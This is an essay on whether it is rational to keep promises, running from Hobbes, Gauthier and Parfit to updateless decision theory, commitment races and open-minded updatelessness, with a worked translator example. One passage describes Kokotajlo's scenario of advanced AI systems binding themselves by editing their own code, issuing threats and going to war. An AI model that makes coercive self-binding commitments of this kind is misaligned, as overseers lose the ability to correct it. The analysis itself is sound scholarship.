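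The Foole can object that Cicero just assumes honour outweighs everything else. The objection is fair but limited. Cicero still shows, more modestly, that a man who cares most about keeping his word isn't mistaken about his own interests when he suffers for it. But he gives someone who lacks that concern no reason to adopt it.

It isn't clear that Regulus had made a bad commitment, either. When he swore his oath, he knew what he would probably suffer for keeping it, and in Cicero's telling he never regrets swearing it. Another of Cicero's stories is closer to the problem. After the battle of Cannae, Hannibal sent ten prisoners to Rome on similar terms. One of them walked back into the camp soon after leaving, pretending to have forgotten something, and later claimed he had already kept his oath to return. Cicero says such fraud makes perjury worse, and reports that the Senate sent the man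 back to Hannibal in chains.

Yet Cicero also says that someone who has promised a ransom to pirates may keep the money, even if he swore to pay, because pirates are everyone's enemies and are not owed good faith. *The Quaker and the Parselmouth*, an essay on honesty, argues instead that you should keep your word even to people who don't keep theirs. It calls reliable people Quakers and those whose promises tell you nothing Actors. A Quaker who breaks his word to an Actor loses something valuable, because his own word becomes less reliable. You should therefore trust dishonourable people less but treat them as honourably as anyone else. In Cicero's example, if pirates expect Romans to pay the ransoms they promise, the next captive can get home by promising one.

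### Constrained maximisation

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without assuming that anybody cares about honour. He used the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, two bank robbers each face two years in prison if both stay silent. If only one informs, he gets one year and his partner gets twelve. If both inform, each gets eleven. Whatever the other does, each serves a year less by informing, so two purely selfish robbers both inform and serve eleven years instead of two. If they had promised each other to stay silent, each would still gain by breaking his word, though both would be better off if both kept it.

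*Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) traces Gauthier's argument back to Hobbes's exchange with the Foole, from which Gauthier draws two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does what is best for himself at the time. A constrained maximiser does her share in a mutually beneficial arrangement, but only if she expects the others to do theirs.

Gauthier sets the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperative partner is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u″* to each, and mutual non-cooperation is worth *u′*, with *u″* larger than *u′* and both between 0 and 1. He then needs three probabilities:

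- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will take him for one of her own kind, while he sees what she is and exploits her.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and so the chance of meeting one.

In all other meetings nobody cooperates, and each gets *u′*. A constrained maximiser therefore starts from *u′*, gains (*u″* − *u′*) when she finds a partner like herself, and loses *u′* when someone exploits her. Her expected payoff is

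*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximiser also starts from *u′*, and gains (1 − *u′*) when he exploits someone. His expected payoff is

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

The constrained maximiser does better if the first figure exceeds the second. Subtracting *u′* from both sides, moving her expected loss to the right and dividing by *rq*(*u″* − *u′*) gives the condition that Gauthier states in the book:

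*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains with what a cooperator gains. The second covers what cooperators lose to cheats, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

If *u′* = 1/3, *u″* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. Gauthier's illustration narrowly meets this condition. His constrained maximisers cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other, and cheats exploit them in one fifth of their meetings, a ratio of 3⅓. Their average payoff is about 0.411, against 0.400 for the cheats. The ratio must exceed 11 if only one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and 2.1 if nine in ten are.

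This improves on Hobbes, who said only that a deceiver cannot count on other people's errors. Gauthier shows how rare those errors have to be. Someone who deceives well enough, among people who are trusting enough, will still do better by cheating. The answer to the Foole therefore depends on how well people judge each other's characters, which philosophers can't settle by argument alone.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen also objects that the formula treats *r* as given, so it covers only a newcomer deciding how to behave among people whose characters are already fixed. If the others are choosing rationally too, *r* depends on what they choose, and Franssen argues that two rational people who confront each other will both choose constrained maximisation only under limited conditions. He adds that a constrained maximiser may misjudge another and exploit her by accident,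 a possibility Gauthier left out.

*Translucent Players* (2014) does not assume that players have fixed characters. Instead, a player believes that if he switches from one act to another, the other player will detect the switch with probability *α* and respond. Suppose Gauthier's payoffs apply again, and you are sure that your partner will cooperate unless she sees you switch to cheating. Cheating is then worth 1 with probability 1 − *α* and 1/3 with probability *α*, while cooperating is worth 2/3. You do better to cooperate if *α* is more than one half. Cooperation is then the selfish choice, so it requires no constraint. But your partner must notice the switch in time to change what she does, and Hobbes was mostly discussing agreements where she has already done her part.

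### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit described such an agreement in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Your car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver around is a stranger. You offer to reward him after he drives you home. You cannot lie convincingly, and you never do what would be worse for yourself. You know you won't pay, because once you are home you will have no selfish reason to. He sees this in your face and leaves you there.

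Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000,000 to you and the reward costs you 1,000. The table compares your position with the translator's, each measured against never having made the promise.

| | Never promised | Keep the promise | Break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | 0, left in the desert | 999,000 | 1,000,000, if the driver misread you |
| Translator | 0, with the other jobs | −5,000 | −2,000 if she compensates the client, 0 if she pays nothing |

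The hitchhiker and the translator would both now rather not do what they promised. The translator wishes she had never promised, but the hitchhiker does not, since without his promise he would still be in the desert. Much of the literature on whether it is rational to keep one's word is about people like the hitchhiker, who made a good commitment that has become a burden to keep. A convincing argument that he should pay would not by itself show that the translator should translate the book.

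Even the argument about the hitchhiker is disputed. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines the two steps of Gauthier's argument. The first is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to deal honestly with people who share it, because no other disposition one could practically have brings more benefit. The second is that once you have this disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit accepts something like the first step but rejects the second. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Likewise, paying the driver might be irrational even though the disposition behind it is useful.

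It is also hard to say what the trait would be. If some mechanism in your head forces you to pay, you haven't chosen to. If you pay because you have come to want to, nothing constrains you. Gauthier himself gave up constrained maximisation in a 2013 essay.

### Whether a past decision counts for anything now

One could support Parfit's verdict by arguing that the past is irrelevant. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (Doody, 2019) discusses "time-slice rationality", the view that every basic requirement of rationality is about how a person's beliefs, desires and actions fit together at one moment. On this view, what you wanted last week matters only if it affects what you want or believe today. The translator may still have reason to stay if she now cares about the client or her own good name, but her decision in March does not by itself give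 her a reason to stay in May.

Doody then tries to explain why changing course looks foolish anyway. Suppose a game show offers you a skiing holiday in one box and a beach holiday in another. You may add a $50 voucher to either box before you choose between them. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher there. Then you start thinking about the slopes and take the skiing holiday, without the voucher. Most people will think you were silly, even though each choice suited your preferences when you made it, and the first was reasonable if you thought you were at least as likely to go on preferring the beach as to change your mind.

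In another version, a die determines which holiday goes in which box. You put the voucher where your favourite holiday will be five times out of six, lose the bet, and take the other box, and nobody calls that irrational. Doody explains the difference by saying that people want to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves. You could have hidden the change of heart by going to the beach, but you couldn't hide the result of the die.

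If Doody is right, some people keep bad promises mainly to avoid admitting that they misjudged. A translator might struggle through a book for this reason, at a cost of 5,000, when the client would happily have accepted 3,000 to release her. She may benefit from looking steady, but she would do well to consider whether that benefit is worth the extra 2,000.

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, gives earlier decisions more authority. He imagines Ulysses as an office worker walking home to Penelope past a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses wants to go home but expects to prefer a beer once his friends call to him, so he decides in advance to keep walking. If only the reasons he has when he acts count, this decision makes no difference. Verbeek replies that people can also have reasons to decide early, such as doubts about their later judgment. In his view, once Ulysses has a plan, he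 should not reconsider it unless he gets new information.

Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting and can see that older boys don't. Mark shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life, because what is good for him will have changed by the time he is sixteen, and he has no reason to think his judgment will be worse then.

A translator who gets bored in chapter three is probably in Ulysses' position. One who has truly come to want a different career is more like Mark, and a court ruling that nobody foresaw clearly counts as new information. On a strict reading, the translator who ignored her inbox isn't allowed to reconsider, because the offers were available to her all along. But Verbeek thinks plans deserve respect partly because people make them when they have time to think, and this translator hadn't used that time.

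A resolution to oneself is also weaker than a promise because the person who made it can undo it by a new act of will. Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved to stop. Back at the table, he realises that his resolution is only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. Ferrero thinks a decision normally guides later conduct because the reasons for it remain stable, so someone who remembers deciding needn't work everything out again. If those reasons have gone, the decision adds little. The translator cannot undo her promise this way, since only the client can release her, but the Foole will ask why that should matter to him.

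### Resolute choice and later regret

Someone who makes a resolute choice carries out an earlier plan even though another act now looks better. Edward McClennen developed the idea, and McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* discusses it alongside Gauthier's. If you can resolve in the desert to pay the driver and then really pay, the driver takes you home. If you can't, you must either stay there or find some device that forces you to pay, which is hard to find in a desert. Being resolute therefore leaves you better off by your own selfish standards.

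Andreou starts from the puzzle that committing to an act seems redundant if you will prefer to do it anyway, and irrational if you won't. She replies that some benefits are available only to people who can commit themselves to something they will not prefer. Saving for retirement can work this way. Each month you would rather spend a little now and leave the saving to your later selves, but if you reason this way every month, you save nothing. A locked account would help, but finding a suitable one takes effort, and a procrastinator will put that off too. If rational people can stick to their plans, they may not need such devices.

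She also suggests, in a point that applies to Parfit's drug, that the conflict between a good procedure and a bad act may come from judging them in different ways. If you compare whole courses of action, paying the driver is part of the best course open to someone whose intentions the driver can read. If you assess each moment separately, you will fault both paying and following the procedure at that moment. This removes the inconsistency, but Parfit and Gauthier would still disagree about which way of judging to use.

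The argument from resoluteness is weaker in the translator's case. Promising and then keeping her word has turned out worse than never promising, so she can't use the hitchhiker's argument. She could say that taking on the book was a good gamble and that she should accept the loss as she would have accepted the gain. That position is respectable, but she would need to explain why the earlier odds should guide her decision now that she knows the result.

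Michael Bratman's no-regret condition is more selective. Roughly, you should stick to an intention if, once the plan is complete, you would be glad you had and would regret it if you hadn't. Ulysses meets the condition, because tomorrow morning he will be glad he went home. The hitchhiker doesn't, at least if he cares only about himself, because once he is safe at home he won't regret having kept the 1,000. The translator's case depends on what she will care about when the book comes out. She will regret having finished it if she cares only about money, but she may well be glad if she would be ashamed to have left the client in trouble.

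Hinchman offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition about regret and proposes recasting it in terms of self-trust. On this view, a person making a commitment must consider how the self who decides relates to the self who acts, as she will later see them both. This seems especially relevant to someone who agreed to something without checking her inbox. Before asking whether she will regret changing her mind, she might ask why she should trust the self who made the original decision.

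### Would she have been better off never promising?

Gauthier proposed another test in "Assure and Threaten" (1994). An agent should carry on with a commitment only if, at each stage, she can expect to do better by continuing than she would have done by never making it. The hitchhiker should pay, even though he could now do better by cheating, because being home and 1,000 poorer is far better than being stranded in the desert.

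The test gives a different result for threats. Suppose a union threatens to strike if the company cuts pay, the company cuts it anyway, and the members would lose more by striking than they could win back. Striking would leave them worse off than if they had never made the threat, so under the test they should not strike. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out even a failed nuclear threat if making it had been rational, but he rejected that position on the basis of the new test.

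Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how Gauthier's test differs from Bratman's. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and the money will be in your account before you have to drink. You would hardly regret leaving the toxin alone afterwards, so Bratman's condition doesn't require you to drink it. Gauthier's test does, because you would be better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than if you had never formed the intention.

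The translator's promise fails Gauthier's test, since she would have done better never to make it. It would pass only if doing the book brought her more than 5,000 in other benefits, such as introductions to the client's friends. Avoiding the harm that a breach would do to her reputation doesn't count as one of those benefits, because she would not have faced that harm if she had never promised. But the harm still matters to what she should do next. If walking out would cost her 8,000 in lost work, she should finish the book even though the promise fails the test. Failing the test shows at most that the promise no longer binds her, not that leaving is wise or that she owes the client nothing.

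The test also excuses too much when applied to one promise at a time. Suppose an insurer takes a premium of 500 from a householder whose home then burns down, and owes him 100,000. The insurer would have been better off never selling that policy, so by this standard it need not pay, and nobody who understood this would buy insurance. Applying the test to the insurer's whole business avoids this problem, because the business is profitable even after it pays its claims. But then the translator should perhaps apply the test to her general practice of booking work in advance. If that practice leaves her better off in most years, she has no special excuse in this one. She would have a better excuse if she had never considered the odds, or if something happened that the practice was never meant to cover. The test doesn't specify how much she should include in the comparison, and the result depends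 on that choice.

### "Prices or Bindings?"

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, asked in "Prices or Bindings?" whether an ethical rule can be broken when enough is at stake or must be kept whatever the consequences. He started from a remark about refusing to break one's word even to save humanity, which he attributes to the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte. Yudkowsky thought this refusal made sense, though most people take it as vanity.

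Yudkowsky thinks a priest should keep silent even if a serial killer confesses and says he will kill again. He argues that if priests made exceptions, the killer would never have come, and nobody could have tried to talk him out of it. He makes the same argument about someone who confesses a plan to wipe out humanity. If others can guess that you would lie once the stakes were high enough, they will stop believing you when it matters most.

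This is the hitchhiker's problem with larger stakes, and it has the same limits. The priest's silence helps only if killers can predict it and come to confess because of it. Someone who would have confessed anyway gives the priest no such reason to stay silent. The argument also assumes that the priest is right to offer secrecy, so it doesn't address what to do about a promise that was a mistake from the start.

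Readers took up that question four years later, when MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, reopened the essay for discussion. DanielLC said that an updateless agent, which follows the policy that looked best from its earlier standpoint, would neither make nor keep a stupid promise, though it might have made some before it began to reason this way. MixedNuts objected that if every promise included the unstated clause "unless my future self decides the promise is stupid", oaths would lose much of their power. TheOtherDave thought that a person who has made a stupid promise must behave either stupidly or dishonourably, and shouldn't be surprised to have no good options.

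TheOtherDave's reply is a useful reminder that the right theory won't remove the bad consequences of a mistake, but it doesn't help much in choosing what to do. Dean Baker also had only second-best options after promising the post to Classics, and there were still reasons to prefer one over another. MixedNuts has the stronger point, because from a promise with that clause the other person learns only what the promisor is likely to feel like doing.

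The readers also discussed agents who keep their word only to people clever enough to predict them. Manfred joked that such an agent will break its word to anyone too slow to realise this. MinibearRex asked how you could know that you are clever enough, and pointed out that people tend to overrate themselves. An agent that makes such exceptions would therefore scare off some of the people it meant to deal with honestly.

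### Could someone keep only wise promises and be trusted as much?

Whether someone can keep her good promises, break her bad ones, and still be trusted depends on when she judges them. In one example, a selfish hitchhiker promises to pay a driver once he gets home, and the driver can tell whether he will. If he would pay only if it served his interests once he was home, he would never pay, so the driver would leave him behind. To get the ride, he must be someone who pays whenever it was wise to promise.

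That rule gives odd results for the translator, who would have to keep only the promises that were wise when she made them. She would have to do the book if she had weighed the odds carefully and been unlucky, but she could leave if she had agreed without reading her inbox. A client would have little reason to trust someone whose carelessness excuses her, particularly since he can't see how carefully she thought before she agreed.

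The amount the client would pay depends on the kind of reliability the translator offers. Suppose that she gets other offers worth 9,000 in one spring out of five, offers worth 4,100 in two, and none in the remaining two. A replacement still costs the client 6,000. If she always keeps her word, he will pay her 4,000 for the book, and she earns 4,000 every spring. Without the book, she would average 3,440, so the promise is a good gamble.

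Now suppose she leaves without paying compensation, but only for the 9,000 offers, and the client knows this. He doesn't trust her to deliver every spring, but he can predict when she won't, so he lowers her fee to 3,500, which keeps his average spending at 4,000 (0.8 × 3,500 + 0.2 × 6,000). She now averages 4,600 (0.8 × 3,500 + 0.2 × 9,000). He is no worse off and she gains 600, so in this case a less binding promise is better than an absolute one.

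All this depends on his knowing that she will stay for the 4,100 offers. If he can't check what she has been offered, she will be tempted to call those exceptional too. She would then leave in three springs out of five, and he would pay only 1,000 for her promise, because 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 6,000 = 4,000. Her average falls to 3,840, less than she would earn by always keeping her word, even though she meant to break it only when that was sensible.

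She could avoid this by naming in advance an exception that the client can verify, such as a written offer above a certain sum. She would still be keeping her word if she used this exit clause. Hume's knave wants to wait until the other person has trusted him and then decide for himself what counts as an exception.

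## Decision theory on commitments made in ignorance

An exit clause can cover only what the parties thought of when they wrote it. The translator and her client might have agreed on an exception for illness or a better offer, but not for the court ruling, which neither had thought of. Decision theorists have asked what an agent should do when it thinks of such a possibility only after committing itself. They mostly study contests in which each side gains by committing before it has had time to think, because an oversight is most likely and can do the most harm in these contests.

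### Why agents may commit too early

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must now swerve or crash. But he could have done the same a moment earlier. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this can turn into a race to commit first.

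He has in mind agents who care only about the consequences of their choices, and not about how the situation arose. Such agents threaten anyone they expect to give in. They also give in to credible threats, unless a reputation for weakness would be worse for them. Whoever commits first can therefore dictate terms to the other, provided the other learns of the commitment before making one too. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away her steering wheel first gains nothing if the other driver throws his away before he hears about it.

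Two agents would do better overall if they both learned more before committing, but each has an incentive to commit sooner. Kokotajlo thinks this could push even clever agents into commitments they haven't thought through. Suppose Mira and Tomas have to share ten sacks of grain. Mira can use all ten, and Tomas can use only five. John Nash's rule for fair bargaining maximises the product of their shares, which gives them five sacks each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get, so Mira gets 6⅔ and Tomas gets 3⅓. If Mira has sworn to punish anyone who demands more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule allows, and Tomas has sworn to punish anyone who demands more than Nash's rule allows, they will fight, although each only meant to resist bullying.

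In Kokotajlo's own version, two advanced AI systems adopt these rules separately, meet many years later and go to war. He asks because an AI might bind itself by changing its own code, which people cannot do. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she had no way to commit to it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from that day on, and he is now glad that he couldn't truly bind himself. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

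### What an updateless agent gains and risks

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a standard example, counterfactual mugging, to show what an updateless agent gains by sticking to its earlier policy. Someone who can predict you perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if you would have paid him on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying brings you nothing, so according to most theories you should refuse. But before the flip you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because such a person gains 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. An updateless agent pays, just as it would pay the driver who rescued it from Parfit's desert.

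An updateless agent has an advantage in a commitment race, since nobody can make it back down by committing first. The danger is that it may have known too little when it made its original calculation, and so left out something important.

Someone who is certain that either X or Y is true remains certain of it however she applies the usual rule for learning from evidence, so she never gives any probability to Z. To take Z seriously, she has to start again with a new set of probabilities.

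### Alice and the driver who always dares

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) work through a game of Chicken of this kind in *Open-minded updatelessness*. Alice faces a driver who moves first and can predict exactly how she will respond. She gets 0 if he swerves and she dares, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash. The driver dares if he predicts that she would then swerve, and swerves if he predicts that she would dare anyway. Alice therefore does best by committing to dare whatever he does.

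Now suppose that some drivers dare no matter what Alice would do. Macé and colleagues call them crazy, though their definition includes drivers who aren't, such as one who has wrongly predicted that Alice will swerve. The researchers think a more realistic case would be a bargainer who has committed to a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of.

Let *p* be the probability, judged before the game starts, that Alice's opponent is one of these drivers. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal driver and −10 against the other kind, so her average is

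(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p* × (−10) = −10*p*.

If her policy is to swerve when the other driver dares, a normal driver will predict this and dare. She then gets −1 against both kinds. Swerving is better when −1 > −10*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/10. At *p* = 1/10, normal drivers are nine times as common as the others, so the 1 she gives up against each normal driver balances the 9 she saves against each of the others.

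At first, though, Alice hasn't thought of drivers who always dare. She commits to daring, sure that her opponent will swerve. She thinks of the other possibility only after he dares. Macé and colleagues compare three ways she could remain updateless.

- A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. This isn't always possible, because the agent may have just discovered a rule that forbids the planned move.
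- An open-minded agent that aims at the best policy works out what probabilities it should have started with, had it thought of everything it has thought of now. It then follows the policy that would have been best at the outset, provided that the policy fits what it has already done.
- An open-minded agent that refuses to be exploited does the same, unless an opponent could profit by making it change its mind. In that case it keeps to a policy that it found acceptable before.

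The *p* that an open-minded Alice uses is still a probability from before the game, so she doesn't raise it after the driver dares. If she gave equal weight to each kind of driver she could think of, *p* would be 1/2. Macé and colleagues offer this only as an unrealistic illustration and suggest that she might instead consider what sort of process would produce drivers who always dare.

| Agent, with *p* = 1/2 | Against a normal driver | Against a driver who always dares | Average |
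|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded, seeks the best policy | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open-minded, refuses exploitation | 0 | −10 | −5 |

### How a normal driver exploits her

A normal driver can exploit the Alice who seeks the best policy. He predicts that she will swerve once she has thought of drivers who always dare, so he dares in order to make her think of them. He doesn't have to convince her that he is one, because the possibility is enough to make her swerve. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0 instead of −1.

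Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent's best move makes it aware of something new, and the policy it then prefers does worse against that opponent than its old policy would have. By this definition, no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal in the agent's later judgment. Once the driver has dared, Alice can only dare or swerve. If *p* is more than 1/10, swerving makes her exploitable, and daring means following a policy she now believes was a mistake from the start. If *p* is below 1/10, there is no conflict, because she keeps daring, and a normal driver foresees this and swerves.

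Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that seeks the best policy, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it. If Alice accepts her new probabilities, she must also accept that a policy of swerving would have been better from the outset. Swerving loses 1 against a normal driver but avoids losing 10 against the other kind, and Alice would have accepted that tradeoff if she had thought of both kinds from the beginning. They think the alternative gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

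They leave open whether an open-minded agent would ever want to make itself closed-minded. It might, for example, if rethinking takes a lot of effort, or if it fears ending up with beliefs it doesn't now endorse. A closed-minded policy may also be easier for others to predict, and so deter them better.

### The translator and the court ruling

By the same reasoning, the translator should ask what she would have promised if she had thought of such court rulings and judged their probability reasonably. She shouldn't ask whether she would have promised the book if she had known this ruling was coming, because nobody could have known that.

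Suppose that a ruling of this kind comes in a fraction *q* of springs and brings her other work worth *V*. As before, the client pays her 4,000 for a promise that she always keeps, and a replacement costs him 6,000. If she had reserved the right to leave after such a ruling, he would have lowered her fee just enough to keep his own average spending at 4,000. Her average income would then be

4,000 + *q*(*V* − 6,000).

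An exception for such rulings would have been worth having if *V* is more than 6,000, however rare they are. If this ruling brings 60,000 worth of work, she would have wanted a way out, and if such rulings come one spring in a thousand, the client would have agreed to it for about 2 off the fee. If it brings only 5,000, she should finish the book, even though neither of them foresaw the ruling. So an unforeseen event doesn't by itself justify leaving.

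Alice's choice depends on how common the second kind of driver is, because she can't tell the two kinds apart and a normal driver can imitate the second kind. A translator can't fake a court ruling, and her client can check that the surprise is real, so it is much safer for her to be open-minded. Still, the client never agreed to the exception and will lose 2,000 if she leaves, so she may well owe him that amount.

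### Does the race simply start again?

Some critics think any way of revoking a commitment defeats its purpose in Chicken. If the other driver knows Alice might reconsider, he has a reason to dare, and she would have done better to bind herself fully. This is true when he is a normal driver, but whether it is true on average depends on *p*, which Alice now thinks she was wrong to leave out.

She could also have set aside some probability at the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. This seems wise, and it might have stopped her from committing so firmly. But she would still have to decide what to do once she faced one of them, a driver who always dares.

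A more serious objection is that open-minded agents could start a new race. If surprising behaviour can make them revise their starting probabilities, their opponents have a reason to adopt alarming strategies as early as possible, so that the agents account for them and give way. One reply is that opponents can gain only by telling an agent things it would have wanted to know anyway. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is also true of ordinary threats. Someone who always gives in to blackmail would want to know that a blackmailer is serious, but he would be better off if blackmailers didn't know that he gives in.

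Much depends on how the agent sets its new probabilities. If Alice assigns equal probability to every kind of driver she can imagine, anyone can frighten her by acting like a new kind. If she instead checks how many drivers really do dare whatever happens, and finds that it is one in fifty, she will keep daring, and a normal driver will gain nothing by trying to scare her.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the difficulty is more general. An agent that learns more can respond better to the world, but letting its actions depend on what it learns also gives others a way to influence it. Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which information to use doesn't avoid this, because that decision would also depend on what the agent had learned. He sees open-mindedness as a way to choose sensible partial commitments, but he doesn't think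 it removes the trade-off.

He also thinks updateless agents may do worse on average in complicated environments, because they can get stuck with bad starting beliefs and fail to coordinate. In Chicken, a driver who waits and responds to what the other does will sometimes lose face but never crash. Two drivers who each commit to daring because they expect the other to be timid will crash and get −10 each. An agent that avoids such gambles may last longer, much as a cautious bettor outlasts one who stakes everything on a favourable bet. But it may also lose so much to bullies that it doesn't last, and Soto doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

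According to Soto, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AI systems to be clever enough to avoid commitment races. Soto doubts this, partly because each system would be dealing with others as complicated as itself. Neither view has been tested. The drivers in these examples predict each other far better than people usually can.

### Demski's defence of revising one's starting beliefs

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, gives a different reason for open-mindedness in updateless decision theory (UDT). He imagines a counterfactual mugging in which the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin flip. If the coin had landed the other way, you would be getting $10,000 a week. An updateless agent pays forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish about giving up so much for a world that never existed.

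The example didn't persuade some of Demski's readers, who were content to go on paying, and he conceded that it only works on people who already share the intuition. His second example is better. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that you will end up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone who would refuse to pay the predictor on Earth. You then find yourself on Earth. If the lizards' reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses to pay the predictor, even though it can see that there are no lizards.

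One reader objected that every kind of agent can have strange starting beliefs. Another objected that for every Lizard World there may be an opposite world that cancels it out. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but still expects imaginary worlds to sway an updateless agent in many situations. An agent that learns in the ordinary way can at least disregard Lizard World once it sees that it is on Earth.

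A third reader pointed out that an updateless agent can adopt a policy of finding something out and then acting on it. Demski replied with the example of an agent that thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be the thing that's valuable. Making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and making puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. Finding out first and then making the right thing averages 95, while making rainbows regardless averages only 50, so the example so far favors finding out first.

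But suppose that whatever is truly valuable also counts in the world where the other hypothesis holds. If rainbows matter, an agent that makes them in both worlds gets 100 for each. Its average is 0.5 × 200 = 100, which beats the 95 it would get by finding out first. An updateless agent therefore makes rainbows even after it discovers that only puppies matter.

The reader doubted that such a hypothesis made sense. Demski replied that it didn't have to, because anyone who starts with an open mind will also start with some nonsensical hypotheses, which are hard to get rid of without learning.

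In Demski's essay, an imaginary critic objects that an updateless agent only departs from what looks best now if it has a good reason, and that learning would make it ignore that reason. Demski replies that a reason based on the agent's starting beliefs is only as good as those beliefs. He asks the critic to imagine designing an AI that should start from human beliefs, given two rival accounts of what those beliefs are. The critic agrees that the AI should find out which account is right rather than act on a mixture of the two forever. Demski thinks we are in much the same position, because we are still working out what we should have believed at the start.

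This goes further than Alice's case, where the only fault in her starting beliefs was a missing possibility. One of the original proponents of open-mindedness replied to Demski that they had meant to allow both kinds of revision. The wider version is attractive because the translator may have thought of everything relevant and still weighed it badly. But it is also easier to abuse, because someone who wants to get out of a promise can usually find a principle by which she should have judged it differently. Demski hasn't yet found a general test for when an agent should revise rather than hold firm.

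### When to use what one has learned

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport take a step towards such a test. They first sketch a proof that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on how it behaves. Such an agent would not need to commit itself by removing its other options. But they concede that the early beliefs of an agent with limited time to think can be almost arbitrary, which makes it questionable to follow the policy that looked best under those beliefs.

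They then change the counterfactual mugging so that the coin may be biased, and the predictor lets you watch some practice flips before the real one. In one version, the predictor considers what you would have done on the other outcome after seeing the same practice flips. You should then use what you saw, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11, the point at which the possible $10 loss and $100 gain balance out. In the other version, the predictor bases your reward on how likely you were to pay across all the practice flips you might have seen, so you should ignore the flips and treat the coin as fair.

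The lesson is to use new information unless other people's treatment of you depended on your not using it. For example, the client set the translator's fee on the understanding that she would stay even if she were offered 4,100, so she should ignore such an offer. But he can't have based the fee on what she would do after a court ruling he had never imagined, so she can take that ruling into account. Demski and colleagues only conjecture that this lesson holds for agents who can't think everything through.

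A policy can also turn out badly even when the original calculation left nothing out. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes a person choosing between two boxes. The left one visibly contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one will cover her living room in glitter. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times would have kept the left box empty if he had expected her to take it. Beforehand, a policy of taking the left box would save her hours of cleaning at a tiny risk of death, so someone who sticks to that policy must now take the box with the bomb.

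She can't appeal to open-mindedness, because she knew about every possibility. Her case is an extreme version of the one in which the translator took a fair gamble and lost. Most people would take the glitter, and it is hard to call them irrational just because a different policy looked slightly better in advance.

The essay recommends a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and invites readers to make it on the count of three and work out the details later. Making the commitment this way would be an example of committing too early. One reader reported that part of their mind began trying to do it, while another part screamed that it would be stupid without thinking it through. The essay also says that the proposal by Macé and colleagues probably doesn't work, but gives no argument for this.

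### Commitments that stay revocable until a set time

One could change how agents make commitments instead of how they reason. Suppose everybody registers commitments in one place, which records the time of each. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and until then its maker may withdraw it. By that deadline, she submits her final decision, which nobody can read until the deadline has passed. She may make that decision depend on someone else's only if the other person's deadline comes first.

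For example, suppose Carla and Dan are playing Chicken. If they crash, each loses 100. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gains 10 and the other loses 20. Carla registers a commitment to dare, and Dan does the same a second later, before hearing about hers. With ordinary commitments they would crash. Here each has a minute to reconsider. Carla decides to keep her commitment, and Dan decides to withdraw his if she keeps hers. She gains 10, and he loses 20 instead of 100.

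Both can do better if a further rule lets Carla's decision depend on a later offer from Dan. He might propose that they both stop, and that he pay her 1 and publicly admit she is braver. She would then end up with 11 and he with −1.

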